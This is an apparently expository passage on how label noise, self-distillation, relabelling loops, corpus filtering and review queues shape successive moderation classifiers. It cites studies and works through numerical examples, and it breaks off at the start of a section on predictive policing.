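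Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analysed the effect in linear regression, where a model estimates coefficients from noisy data. They assumed regularisation, which pulls the estimates towards zero to limit the influence of noise. Suppose the true value of one coefficient is 1, and regularisation shrinks its estimate to 80% of the unregularised value. The teacher's estimate is then 0.8 × (1 + noise). A student trained only on the teacher's predictions shrinks the estimate again, to 0.64 × (1 + noise). This second shrinkage reduces the influence of the noise but also moves the estimate further from the true value on average.

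The exchange is worthwhile only when there is enough noise. With no noise, the squared error rises from 0.04 to about 0.13. With a noise variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 0.68 to about 0.54. Das and Sanghavi found the same pattern in image classifiers. Students trained only on their teachers' predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained more as the share of corrupted labels rose. Increasing the regularisation has a similar effect, but Das and Sanghavi give a condition under which self-distillation works better even when both are optimally tuned.

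Das and Sanghavi train the student on a mixture of the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ, and the original labels, with weight 1 − ξ. Developers normally keep ξ between 0 and 1, but when 30% or 50% of the labels were corrupted, values above 1 worked better on several datasets. Such values give the original labels a negative weight, so training pushes the student away from them. This would be risky for a moderation classifier if people had assigned the original labels and the teacher's predictions differed from them only on rare, difficult examples.

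*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) extended the analysis to several classes and many rounds. Jeong and Chung show that each round roughly replaces an item's label with an average over items with similar features. Every round multiplies the table of labels by the same matrix. Any set of labels is a sum of patterns, and each round shrinks each pattern by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue.

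In a made-up example with two classes, the average label over the whole dataset stays the same from round to round. Each round, the difference between the classes keeps 80% of its size, and the random variation within each class keeps 30%. After three rounds, 51% of the difference remains but only about 3% of the random variation, so the classes are much easier to tell apart. After 20 rounds, almost no random variation is left, but only about 1% of the difference remains. Every item now gets nearly the same output, so small irregularities can decide how it is classified.

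In Jeong and Chung's analysis, a few rounds bring out the differences between classes, but further rounds leave only the single largest pattern, and accuracy falls. They also work out how corrupted the labels can be, and how many rounds are needed, for the final model to classify every new item correctly. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the classes are equally common and that the similarity between any two items depends only on their true classes. A coded threat that resembles a harmless post more than it resembles an open threat breaks the second assumption, and averaging then gives it the wrong label.

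Jeong and Chung found that when the labels are very noisy, giving the student the teacher's two most likely classes for each item, with equal weight, can replace many rounds. The student learns from the whole dataset which of the two fits. This might help a classifier that sorts content into many categories of harm, but it can't help one that only decides between safe and unsafe, because the top two classes would be the same for every item.

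Perfect accuracy is impossible when the classes overlap, as they do in most moderation problems. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied that case with a simple linear classifier on simulated data. They derived the main formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checked them against simulations.

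With clean labels, one round of self-distillation reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noisy labels the gains were much larger, and hard labels produced most of the improvement, so the extra detail in the teacher's probabilities mattered little. When 40% of labels were wrong and there were at least ten items per feature, three rounds brought the classifier almost to the accuracy it would have had with true labels. With fewer than about 0.2 items per feature, even ten rounds helped very little, because the first teacher was too weak to correct anything. Medium-sized datasets gained the most because they had enough data to train a useful teacher, but the first model still had plenty of room to improve.

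Too many rounds of training can undo these gains. In a version with very strong regularisation and relatively little data, Takanami and colleagues show that repeating the process endlessly reduces the classifier to random guessing. The useful signal peaks in the first few rounds, while the uncertainty keeps growing. Stopping near the peak worked almost as well as tuning every setting in every round.

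Unequal class sizes cause another problem. A linear classifier has a constant term that moves its boundary towards one class or the other. When one class was more common in simulations, repeated rounds improved the direction of the boundary but shifted its position. If the shift is large enough, the classifier puts most items in a single class. Fixing the constant term at its value from the initial training largely solved the problem. The rarer class made up 40% of the data in these simulations, but harmful posts are usually far rarer in real traffic, so moderation teams have good reason to watch for this shift.

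Takanami and colleagues also tested one round of self-distillation on real photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels reversed. It improved accuracy by about 5% for medium-sized training sets, and by less when they started from a stronger image model.

Larger models can keep improving for several rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a judge (a model that evaluates other models' answers) on data the judge generates and filters itself. The first round improved its results by 10% on average across two benchmarks, and later rounds by about 3% each. The share of generated data that passed the filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round, so the judge had more data to learn from as it improved. The theoretical models above don't allow for this because their training items never change.

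### Correcting labels with known class shares

Self-distillation adds no new information about the items. It assumes that similar items should have the same label. Another approach adds a small piece of outside information, the share of harmful items in each of two groups.

A language model first sorts unlabelled items into a "harmful" pile and an "acceptable" pile. Both contain mistakes, but the first pile should have a higher proportion of harmful items. A method called unlabelled-unlabelled (UU) learning then trains a classifier from the differences between the piles. The classifier relabels the whole collection into two cleaner piles, and the process repeats.

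The calculation is easiest to follow for a single phrase. Suppose 60% of the first pile and 20% of the second are really harmful, and the phrase appears in 13% of the first pile and 5% of the second. Let *H* be the proportion of harmful items that contain the phrase and *S* the proportion of acceptable items that do. Then:

0.6*H* + 0.4*S* = 0.13

0.2*H* + 0.8*S* = 0.05

The solution is *H* = 0.21 and *S* = 0.01, so the phrase is 21 times as common in harmful items as in acceptable ones, even though it was less than three times as common in the first pile as in the second. The calculation doesn't require knowing which individual labels were wrong. UU learning applies the same correction to a classifier's training errors, so it can use all the features of an item at once.

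The correction depends on knowing the shares. If a team believed the piles were 90% and 10% harmful, the same equations would give 0.14 and 0.04, and the phrase would look only 3.5 times as common in harmful items. People can estimate the shares by labelling a random sample from each pile. With 50 labels from a pile that is 60% harmful, the estimate would usually be within about 14 percentage points of the truth. This takes far less human labour than relabelling the whole collection, but an error of 14 points could still distort the results noticeably.

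A more serious limitation is that the equations use the same *H* for both piles, which assumes that the harmful items in one are like those in the other. This holds if the language model made random errors, but not if it passed every coded threat. Suppose the flowers phrase appears in 4% of the "acceptable" pile and never in the "harmful" one. With the original shares, the equations give *S* = 0.06 and *H* = −0.04, which is impossible for a proportion. The classifier would treat the phrase as evidence that a post is acceptable, even if the share of harmful items in each pile were known exactly.

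### Labelling after reasoning

A model can also produce better labels than those it was trained on by using more computation to produce them. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested this with language models that classify conversations and records of AI agents' actions. The models, from the Qwen3 family, could answer at once or write out their reasoning first.

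Reasoning made the models considerably more accurate. Martin and Roger had also found that training a model to answer at once improved its verdicts after reasoning, although the training data contained no reasoning. They combined the two findings in a loop:

1. The current model reasons about each item in the dataset and assigns a label.
2. Training teaches the model to give that label immediately, as a single token.
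3. The improved model reasons about the items again and replaces the labels.

Martin and Roger did this five times without using any true labels in training. The model improved in every round, and by the end it performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. This held whether the model answered immediately, reasoned once, or had its scores averaged over several attempts at reasoning.

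In this loop the teacher has an advantage over the student because it reasons about each item before labeling it. That reasoning can apply the written criteria to details that an immediate answer misses. Training then lets the student catch some of those details without reasoning, so the next teacher starts from a stronger model. In ordinary self-distillation, the teacher and student process an item in the same way, so the teacher's only advantage is that it has averaged over noisy labels.

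A model reasons from what it already knows and what is in the item. A forum post might say "Time to send the councillor flowers" as a coded message. If earlier messages in the same record make the meaning clear, a model that reasons may connect them to the post. If the post stands alone and the code is new, more computation is unlikely to reveal the meaning. The model would probably still label every such post acceptable, and the next round of training would teach it to do so faster.

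The experiment is encouraging because the loop kept improving over five rounds, but the case was favourable because the starting model could already do the task fairly well when it reasoned. If a model consistently misinterpreted the policy in its reasoning, there would be no true labels to correct it.

### Checks from outside the training labels

A loop can also gain information from a check that decides which new labels to accept. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models train each round on labels for larger problems, built from answers to smaller parts. Labels for addition problems stayed more than 96% correct throughout with a filter, but their accuracy fell from 38.0% to 3.2% without one. The mistakes arose where a digit carried from one block of the sum to the next, which happens in more places in larger sums. Averaging can't remove these mistakes because they have the same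 cause every time, but a filter can reject the affected labels before the model learns from them.

Moderation lacks the definite answers that arithmetic has, so people would usually have to provide a moderation team's check. This check can require few labels. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures the coverage of a judge that evaluates AI agents, meaning the share of cases the judge can decide alone while keeping its errors below a guaranteed limit. On one set of web tasks, a judge trained on other kinds of task reached a coverage of 56.0%. It was then trained on its own verdicts on the web tasks, with 175 labelled examples used to determine which verdicts were reliable enough to include. Coverage rose to 58.5%, as high as for a judge trained on labelled web tasks. When the same 175 labels were used as ordinary training data instead, coverage was only 54.0%.

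A second round on the same web tasks reduced coverage to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of the labels added in that round were wrong. The check had limited the number of errors but had not controlled which kinds of case entered the training set. The pool was small and skewed toward one verdict, and training on it again made the imbalance worse. On another set of tasks with a much larger pool, coverage held steady, at 34.3% after the first round and 34.7% after the second.

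## When later generations repeat and enlarge label errors

Retraining averages out many random errors, but an error that affects the same kind of post every time can survive or get worse. Suppose members of a forum use "send him flowers" as a threat, and the old classifier passes 30% of these threats. If a new classifier trained on its labels also passes 30%, it has copied the error. If the new one passes 35% and its successor 40%, the error is growing.

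A label can also become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the forum used to allow insults aimed at politicians, and moderators correctly labelled them acceptable. If the forum then bans these insults, a classifier trained on the old labels will learn a rule that no longer applies. Checking the moderators' work against the rules of the time would reveal no errors.

### How fast a bias can grow

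Let the bias of a classifier be the gap between the share of some kind of post that it passes and the share that people would pass, in percentage points. Write *b*(*t*) for the bias of generation *t*. People assign a share *h* of the next generation's labels, without bias, and the predecessor assigns the rest. The average bias in the new labels is then (1 − *h*) × *b*(*t* − 1). If each training run adds another *d* points in the same direction, the successor's bias is:

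*b*(*t*) = (1 − *h*) × *b*(*t* − 1) + *d*

The first classifier learns only from people, so its bias is just *d*. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

*b*(*t*) = *d* × (1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)ᵗ)

If *h* is above zero, this sum approaches *d*/*h*. If *h* is zero, the bias rises by *d* in every generation until the classifier misjudges every post of that kind. The table starts from a bias of 1 point. In the first two rows, later training runs add no bias, so the error can only persist or fade.

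| Bias added per generation (*d*) | Human share (*h*) | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | none |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

After one further generation, the bias is 2 points in a loop with no human labels and 1.9 points in a loop with 10% human labels. A trial of one or two rounds would therefore show little about where the bias will end up. With 10% human labels, the bias is less than halfway to its limit even after five further generations.

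The formula rests on several simplifications:

- People make no systematic errors. If they have a bias of *a* points themselves, the limit becomes *a* + *d*/*h*.
- Human labels are spread evenly over all kinds of post. For a kind that people never label, *h* is effectively zero, however many labels they supply elsewhere.
- Each training run adds the same *d*, and the successor otherwise reproduces the average bias of its labels.
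- Each generation trains only on new labels and discards the old ones.

A classifier may copy a real bias without enlarging it. For example, a smaller classifier trained on the labels of TikTok's slower model could inherit the extra false alarms that Chen and colleagues found in one language group. It would enlarge the excess only if its own training also added false alarms for that group. If it then labelled data for a successor, the excess could grow again.

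### A limit for datasets that keep growing

Many teams add newly labeled items to their old data instead of starting afresh. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this case in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round, the dataset gains *m* new items labeled by humans and *k* labeled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far.

Their result depends on the calibration error, δ, which limits how far the bias of a trained model's predictions can differ, on average, from the bias of its training labels. If this error doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's expected bias never exceeds:

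(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

The human share *h* is *m*/(*m* + *k*), so this is δ/*h*, the same form as the limit *d*/*h* above.

The proof follows the bias of the dataset, *a*(*t*), from round to round. The *m* new human labels add no bias. The *k* model labels carry at most the bias of the previous dataset plus δ. If the dataset now has *n* items, then:

*a*(*t*) ≤ (*n* − *m*)/*n* × *a*(*t* − 1) + *k*/*n* × δ

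The right-hand side stops growing when the dataset's bias reaches (*k*/*m*) × δ. A model trained on that dataset can add another δ, which brings the total to (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

The initial human labels slow the approach to this limit because they keep diluting the errors. Suppose a dataset starts with 50,000 human labels and gains 5,000 labels per round, 80% of them from models. The simple limit is 5δ, but the full formula gives a bound of only about 2.5δ after 90 rounds.

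The theorem also describes a worst case, in which every training run pushes the bias in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. In a revised version of the paper, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) list other assumptions that may fail in practice: that people's data and labels follow the same pattern throughout, that the share of model labels stays constant, and that only one model is involved. The first assumption fails when forum members invent a new code word.

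### Choosing the likeliest label or sampling one

A classifier can add a large bias even when it makes the best possible guess about every item. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the photographs are labelled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most likely label therefore labels every new photograph "nurse". If these newly labelled photographs double the size of the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

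A classifier could instead sample its labels, calling each woman a nurse with a probability of two-thirds. The share of nurses would then stay at about 67%, but sampling labels only 56% of individual photographs correctly, compared with 67% for always choosing "nurse". The most accurate way to label individual photographs can therefore produce poor training data.

The same thing can happen with an ambiguous phrase in moderation. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 posts that mention sending flowers, and 300 are threats that can't be distinguished from the rest by their text alone. A well-calibrated classifier gives every such post a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels the next 1,000 such posts acceptable. The combined data now contain 300 labelled threats in 2,000 posts, so the next classifier's score falls to 0.15. Another 1,000 model labels lower it to 0.10.

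This damages the scores as well as the verdicts. A team worried about threats could have caught these posts by lowering the first classifier's threshold to 0.2, though with many false alarms. In the next generation, the same threshold would miss them all. Sampling would keep the proportion near 30%, and so would storing the score of 0.3 as the training label instead of rounding it to "acceptable". But neither method would correct an existing bias, such as people having recognised only half of the threats.

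Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they make no random draws. A network that fits all its training labels exactly tends to give a new item the label of a few very similar items. If 30% of the labels in a group are "harmful", the network will mark roughly 30% of new items in that group as harmful. Taori and Hashimoto rely on a conjecture, called distributional generalisation, that this holds for broad groups the network can tell apart.

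Labeling each post by a majority vote of 25 similar posts makes a minority label rarer. Where 30% of the labels are "harmful", the vote would mark only about 2% of posts as harmful. This removes most of the errors if the 30% were random mistakes, but it misses most of the real threats if the labels were correct.

### What happened in three experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on image classification, labelling the people in photographs, and text generation, adding 5,000 items each round. The table gives their main results.

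| What they measured | Level in the human data | Rounds | Human share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified as dogs | 50% | 90 | 0.2 | Rose by 0.8 points |
| Images classified as dogs | 50% | 90 | 0.5 | Rose by 0.3 points |
| People labelled female in mostly female activities | 70% | 16 | 0.2 | Rose from 90% to 97% |
| People labelled female in mostly female activities | 70% | 16 | 0.5 | Rose from 90% to 95% |
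| Quotation marks per text, likeliest continuation | 0.1 | 13 | 0.2 | Rose from 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Quotation marks per text, sampled continuation | 0.1 | 13 | 0.2 | Rose from 0.4 to 0.6 |

The image experiment used small pictures, half of them dogs and the rest divided among nine other classes. The bias towards dogs grew only slightly, as the theory predicts for a network that behaves like a sampler. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points with 20% human labels and 2.4 points with 50%, because the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. A team that tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed the growing bias.

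The extra data also helped limit the bias, which grew more when Taori and Hashimoto trained each new model on a random 50,000 images from the growing collection instead of all of it. The bias fell in some variants with half human labels, such as one that started from only 20,000 images. They suggest that the larger datasets reduced the calibration error faster than the loop added bias.

The photograph experiment had a much worse starting point. The model had to identify the activity in a picture and label the people taking part. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female, the average was 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. It had learned only from human labels, so this 20-point jump happened before any feedback. Even with half human labels, a calibration error of 20 points gives a limit of 40 points, which is useless here because it would take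 the prediction above 100%. The extra human labels made little difference.

Bias also grew in the other direction. In activities where 20% to 40% of the people were female, fewer than 10% of predictions were female. An average over all activities could hide both changes. Similarly, a moderation classifier could produce more false alarms in one dialect and more misses in another without changing its overall flagging rate.

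In the text experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences taken from web pages, many of them toxic. Beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, produced increasingly repetitive text. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough sign of the repetition. The count exceeded the theoretical limit because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the more likely candidates, was far more stable.

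Toxicity changed less. An existing classifier rated 23% of the human continuations toxic, compared with 14.5% of those written by the first models. After 13 rounds, the models' rate was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. That fall took the model further from the data it was meant to reproduce, even if lower toxicity sounds welcome. No people judged the outputs in this experiment, and the toxicity classifier never changed.

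Taori and Hashimoto stabilised beam search by training the model until it nearly memorised its data, which reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the 2023 version of *Data Feedback Loops* reports that the text became less coherent and that 25% of its short word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%. Memorisation would be an awkward remedy for moderation because it would also preserve the random errors that averaging removes.

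### Disparities that grow before general quality falls

Repeated training on generated data can cause model collapse, in which each generation drifts further from the original data and rare kinds of example gradually disappear. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* whether social biases grow before the usual signs of collapse appear, a pattern they call fairness collapse.

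Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on about 28,000 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process four more times. In the main version, the model wrote each new biography by continuing from the first 30 tokens of a human one. To test the model, the researchers had it read held-out human biographies and choose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician.

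The fairness measure compares how often the model correctly identifies men's and women's professions. Proskurina and colleagues calculated the difference for each profession, then took the root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large differences. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and ran a control in which the model trained on the human biographies every time.

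| Further rounds of training | Gender gap, generated text | Gender gap, human text | MMLU score, generated text | MMLU score, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

After one round of training on generated text, the gap had grown by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had hardly changed. The gap didn't grow in the control, which used human text, and this makes the result more convincing. But the control also complicates the comparison with general quality, because MMLU scores fell at nearly the same rate with both kinds of text. That decline probably came from repeated training on a small set of biographies, regardless of whether people or a model wrote them.

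The gap between men and women changed much more than average for some professions. The model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses after the first training run, and 43 points less often after five rounds of training on generated text. For professors, the gap in favour of men grew from 22 to 31 points.

Accuracy was of little use for detecting the growing gap. In another version, each round started again from the original model, and the biographies came from prompts with three human examples. Over four rounds, accuracy in identifying professions rose from 80.1% to 83.4%, while the gap grew from 13.2 to 19.7 points. Proskurina and colleagues also report that the model became better at predicting its training text. This is weak evidence of quality, because they measured it on each round's new text, and generated text is often more predictable than human writing.

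The gap between groups can also shrink because a classifier has become worse for both. When the model kept training on its own few-shot biographies without restarting, the gap peaked at 18.8 points after two rounds and then fell to 13.5. By that point its MMLU score was 24.6%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

These results cover one small model and one kind of text, and the gap sometimes changed by about 4 points between neighbouring rounds, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

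### What applies to moderation labels

Model collapse doesn't carry over directly to a classifier that labels real posts. A text generator writes the whole training example, so an unusual way of speaking can vanish from the data. A moderation classifier adds only the label, while users keep supplying new and varied posts. Successive classifiers can still exaggerate a pattern, such as treating a dialect as hostile, because each generation learns it again from the labels. Pipelines like BingoGuard, in which models write the harmful examples, could suffer from both problems if developers repeated them over many generations.

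In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels from its predecessor. A fixed generator supplied the images, so only the labels changed. In two tasks, the classifiers decided whether a coloured digit was below five, and the colours defined two artificial groups. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%. In one of the tasks, the difference in error rates between the groups grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

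When Wyllie and colleagues also trained each new image generator on its predecessor's images, the damage came much sooner. The images became useless for training after 15 generations in one task and five in the other. Label errors alone can therefore build up over a long chain, but losing the variety of the examples did far more damage.

Mixing in an equal amount of original data greatly slowed the decline when only the labels passed from one classifier to the next. Balancing each training batch by group and label also helped on three of the four datasets, even though the labels still came from the previous classifier. It didn't help on the fourth, a dataset of faces, because the generator rarely produced people from some groups. A moderation team could try balancing with languages or dialects as the groups, but it would need to know which one each post belongs to.

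No published experiment appears to follow a toxicity classifier or guard model over several generations and measure how particular kinds of error change against human labels. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tracks fairness in image classifiers, but its training data include generated images. Martin and Roger's five rounds of relabelling come closer because their models classified conversations. Those models improved every round, but as the dog images show, a bias can grow while overall performance improves.

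Nobody can therefore say whether *d* is typically a tenth of a point or several points in moderation. Before any loop begins, a team can get a first estimate for its own classifier by training it on human labels and running it on other human-labelled posts. For each kind of post, the team then compares the share the classifier flags with the share people flagged. Taori and Hashimoto estimated calibration error in a similar way from their first model, although later models could have a larger error.

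### Labels that a new policy has made wrong

An outdated label can do as much damage as a mistaken one. In *CaseLaw*, another version of the paper on deciding new cases from a library of old ones, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a policy change affected the labels on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk under the original policy and a revised one with detailed exemptions. The revision changed 10,000 labels, or 20%.

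| System | Average precision, original policy | Average precision, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Language model shown similar old cases with their original labels | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Language model given the policy but no examples | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Case library with updated labels | 84.6% | 82.9% |

The language model with no examples was not given any old labels, but its precision still fell by about 4 points. The revised policy may therefore be harder to apply, which would explain part of the decline in the other systems. Even allowing for this, the fine-tuned classifier and the system with old labels lost substantial precision. Average recall followed the same pattern.

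A feedback loop can preserve an old rule in the training data long after the policy changes. Suppose 6,000 stored posts have labels that the new policy reverses, and people label 500 similar posts each month under the new rule. After a year, there are as many new labels as old ones. But if people label only 50 of the 500, and a classifier trained on the old data labels the other 450, the data gains nine labels that follow the old rule for every one that follows the new rule, so the new labels never catch up.

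When each classifier labels training data for the next, labels from an old policy have the same effect as biased human labels. Adding more of them doesn't help, even though people assigned every one correctly at the time. A reference set labelled under the old policy causes a similar problem, because a new classifier's correct verdicts would count as errors and developers could keep the classifier that follows the outdated rule.

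A team that can't relabel all its old data can still record which version of the policy each label followed. When the policy changes, the team can search for the kinds of post affected and relabel or remove those examples before the next training run. Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by changing the labels in their library, but someone still has to find the affected cases. They also warn that many nearly identical cases can amplify a shared annotation error and outweigh better examples. A cluster of old labels that a team overlooked could have the same effect.

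## What filtering and review queues hide from the next classifier

People can correct a wrong or outdated label later because the dataset still contains the post. If a moderator learns what "send him flowers" means on the forum, people can search for the phrase and relabel every post containing it that the old classifier marked acceptable. But the search will miss any post that a filter deleted from the training set and, if the platform trains only on reviewed posts, any post that no reviewer ever saw.

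Filters and review queues tend to hide opposite kinds of harmful content. A filter that removes harmful documents from a training corpus deletes only those it detects, so the next model trains on few open threats but plenty of coded ones. A review queue sends human reviewers the posts that the classifier flags, so the next classifier gets human labels for open threats and none for coded ones.

### Filtering the same corpus repeatedly

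Developers of language models often remove harmful documents from the text they train on. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing this repeatedly and calls the method iterative corpus curation. It requires a written policy and a threshold, τ, and each pass has three steps:

1. Train a model on the current corpus.
2. Have the model score how badly each document violates the policy.
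3. Delete every document that scores τ or higher, and start again with the rest.

In the second step, the model acts as a moderation classifier. Young hopes that cleaner data will produce better filters, so that the first model catches slurs and explicit instructions for violence and later ones catch subtler material. Nobody has shown that this happens. The paper supports the method only with mathematics and argument, because Young lacked the means to train language models from scratch. Young asks others to try five to ten passes with a medium-sized model.

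The process must eventually converge because a pass can delete documents but never add any, so a corpus of *N* documents can shrink at most *N* times. Young adds that this happens within *N* passes, which is true if training on the same corpus always produces the same model. Real training involves some randomness, so one pass could delete nothing and the next could delete something.

Young calls the endpoint a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it scores every document in it below τ. This is a weak guarantee, and Young acknowledges that it doesn't ensure agreement with human values. A filter that deleted documents at random would also converge. An empty corpus is self-consistent because it has no documents to reject. A corpus full of threats about flowers is also self-consistent if the model trained on it scores them as harmless.

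### What five passes would leave behind

Young also calculates how fast harmful content would disappear. If each pass removes a fraction *p* of what remains, the share left after *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one half, 3.1% is left after five passes.

This assumption is more demanding than it looks, though Young presents it as modest because the filter never has to improve. Every document that survives the first pass scored below τ, so running the same model again would delete nothing. For the formula to hold, the second model must reject half of the harmful documents that the first accepted, and the third must reject half of those that both earlier models accepted. Retraining will shift some scores, especially near the threshold, but it gives a model no new information about a code that its predecessors scored as small talk.

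Suppose instead that 20% of the harmful documents are undetectable to every generation, and that each pass removes half of the detectable ones and wrongly deletes 2% of the remaining acceptable documents.

| Passes | Harmful documents left if all are detectable | Harmful documents left if 20% are undetectable | Acceptable documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 2.0% |
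| 2 | 25% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

After five passes, 22.5% of the harmful documents remain instead of 3.1%, and almost 90% of those remaining are undetectable. Further passes can't bring the share of harmful documents that remain below 20%.

The number of harmful documents deleted halves with every pass in both cases, so a team could not tell from the deletions which case it was in. A team that watched the deletions dwindle could reasonably conclude that the harm was running out. SafeVision's filter was removing less than 1% of its images by the fourth round, which is compatible with either case.

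The last column shows a problem specific to deletion. When models relabel data, a later model can reverse an earlier random mistake, but deletion is final. An acceptable document survives five passes only if all five models accept it, so random false alarms add up. If every model makes the same systematic mistake, such as rejecting a dialect, the first pass removes those documents and no later model learns from them.

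Young's bound on how many useful documents the method can lose leaves out false alarms. Young claims that the lost share is at most the share of harmful documents removed times the share of useful documents that are also harmful. If no document is both harmful and useful, the bound is zero, but the filter in the table has already removed 2% of the acceptable documents after one pass.

A gentler version of the proposal lowers a document's chance of being sampled instead of deleting it. In each round, the model compares documents in pairs, and each document's weight is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. If two documents started with equal weight and one won 30% of its comparisons each round while the other won 60%, the first would have 1/32 of the second's weight after five rounds. But it would still be in the corpus, and a later model could raise its weight again.

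### Diminishing returns and exposure to harm

Young expects later passes to achieve less but argues that this is no reason to stop at one. If the first pass catches 80% of the harmful content and the second catches half of the rest, together they remove 90%. That is fair, but the calculation leaves out the acceptable documents wrongly deleted. Suppose 1% of a million documents are harmful and a fifth of those are undetectable. At the error rates in the table, the fifth pass would delete 250 harmful documents and about 18,000 acceptable ones.

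A more basic worry is that a model may need training on harmful content to recognise it, in which case each pass would make the next filter worse. Young thinks the danger is limited. A violent rant would look very different from the training data of a model trained on textbooks and encyclopaedias, and that difference could be enough to flag it. Exposure might matter more for subtle material with both good and bad uses, which Young expects to dominate only in later passes.

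The argument is plausible for open threats, but unusual text isn't necessarily harmful. A rare dialect or a frank account of an injury would also stand out from a clean corpus, while "send him flowers" would not. Young accepts that the filter could get worse and the process could stall or drift. A moderation team could avoid much of the problem by keeping the deleted documents in a separate labelled collection, then training its classifier on that collection and its language model on the cleaned corpus.

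Keeping the deleted documents would also help people check the filter. Young points out that people can read a sample of the final corpus, which is easier than working out what a model has learned from it. That sample may include threats the filter missed, but none of the acceptable documents it deleted.

### Training only on what people reviewed

Review queues create the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that person, so the known outcomes don't represent all defendants. Similarly, a moderation classifier often decides which posts get a human verdict.

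A platform needs to estimate the probability that a post is harmful, given its features. It can use reviewed posts to estimate only the probability that a post is harmful given its features *and* the fact that somebody reviewed it. If reviewers see a random tenth of the posts in a category, the two probabilities are the same for that category. The platform can then correct for the missing nine-tenths by counting each reviewed post ten times, a method called inverse probability weighting. The method fails for posts that had no chance of review, because they have no human labels to count more heavily.

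De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such gaps are normal when people or systems select cases by predicting the outcome. A model can only extrapolate into the gap. They tested the consequences with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers altered the records so that workers had correctly screened out all but the cases most likely to be investigated. A model trained only on the investigated cases then made serious errors on the others, which went undetected unless the test set included screened-out cases.

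A moderation team that draws its reference set from the review queue would have the same blind spot. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system the new one is meant to improve.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gap with the experts' own decisions. When workers almost never investigate a kind of case, the researchers add those cases to the training data and label them with the workers' verdict. This is reasonable if experts who consistently agree are usually right. It would be a mistake for a platform to use a classifier's verdicts instead, because it would then add its lowest-scoring posts with the label "acceptable", which is how the threats about flowers entered the forum's training data.

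### A parallel from predictive policing

Selective data can also influence what is selected next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which red balls stand for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in another. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and returned, and the only police officer goes to the area matching its colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

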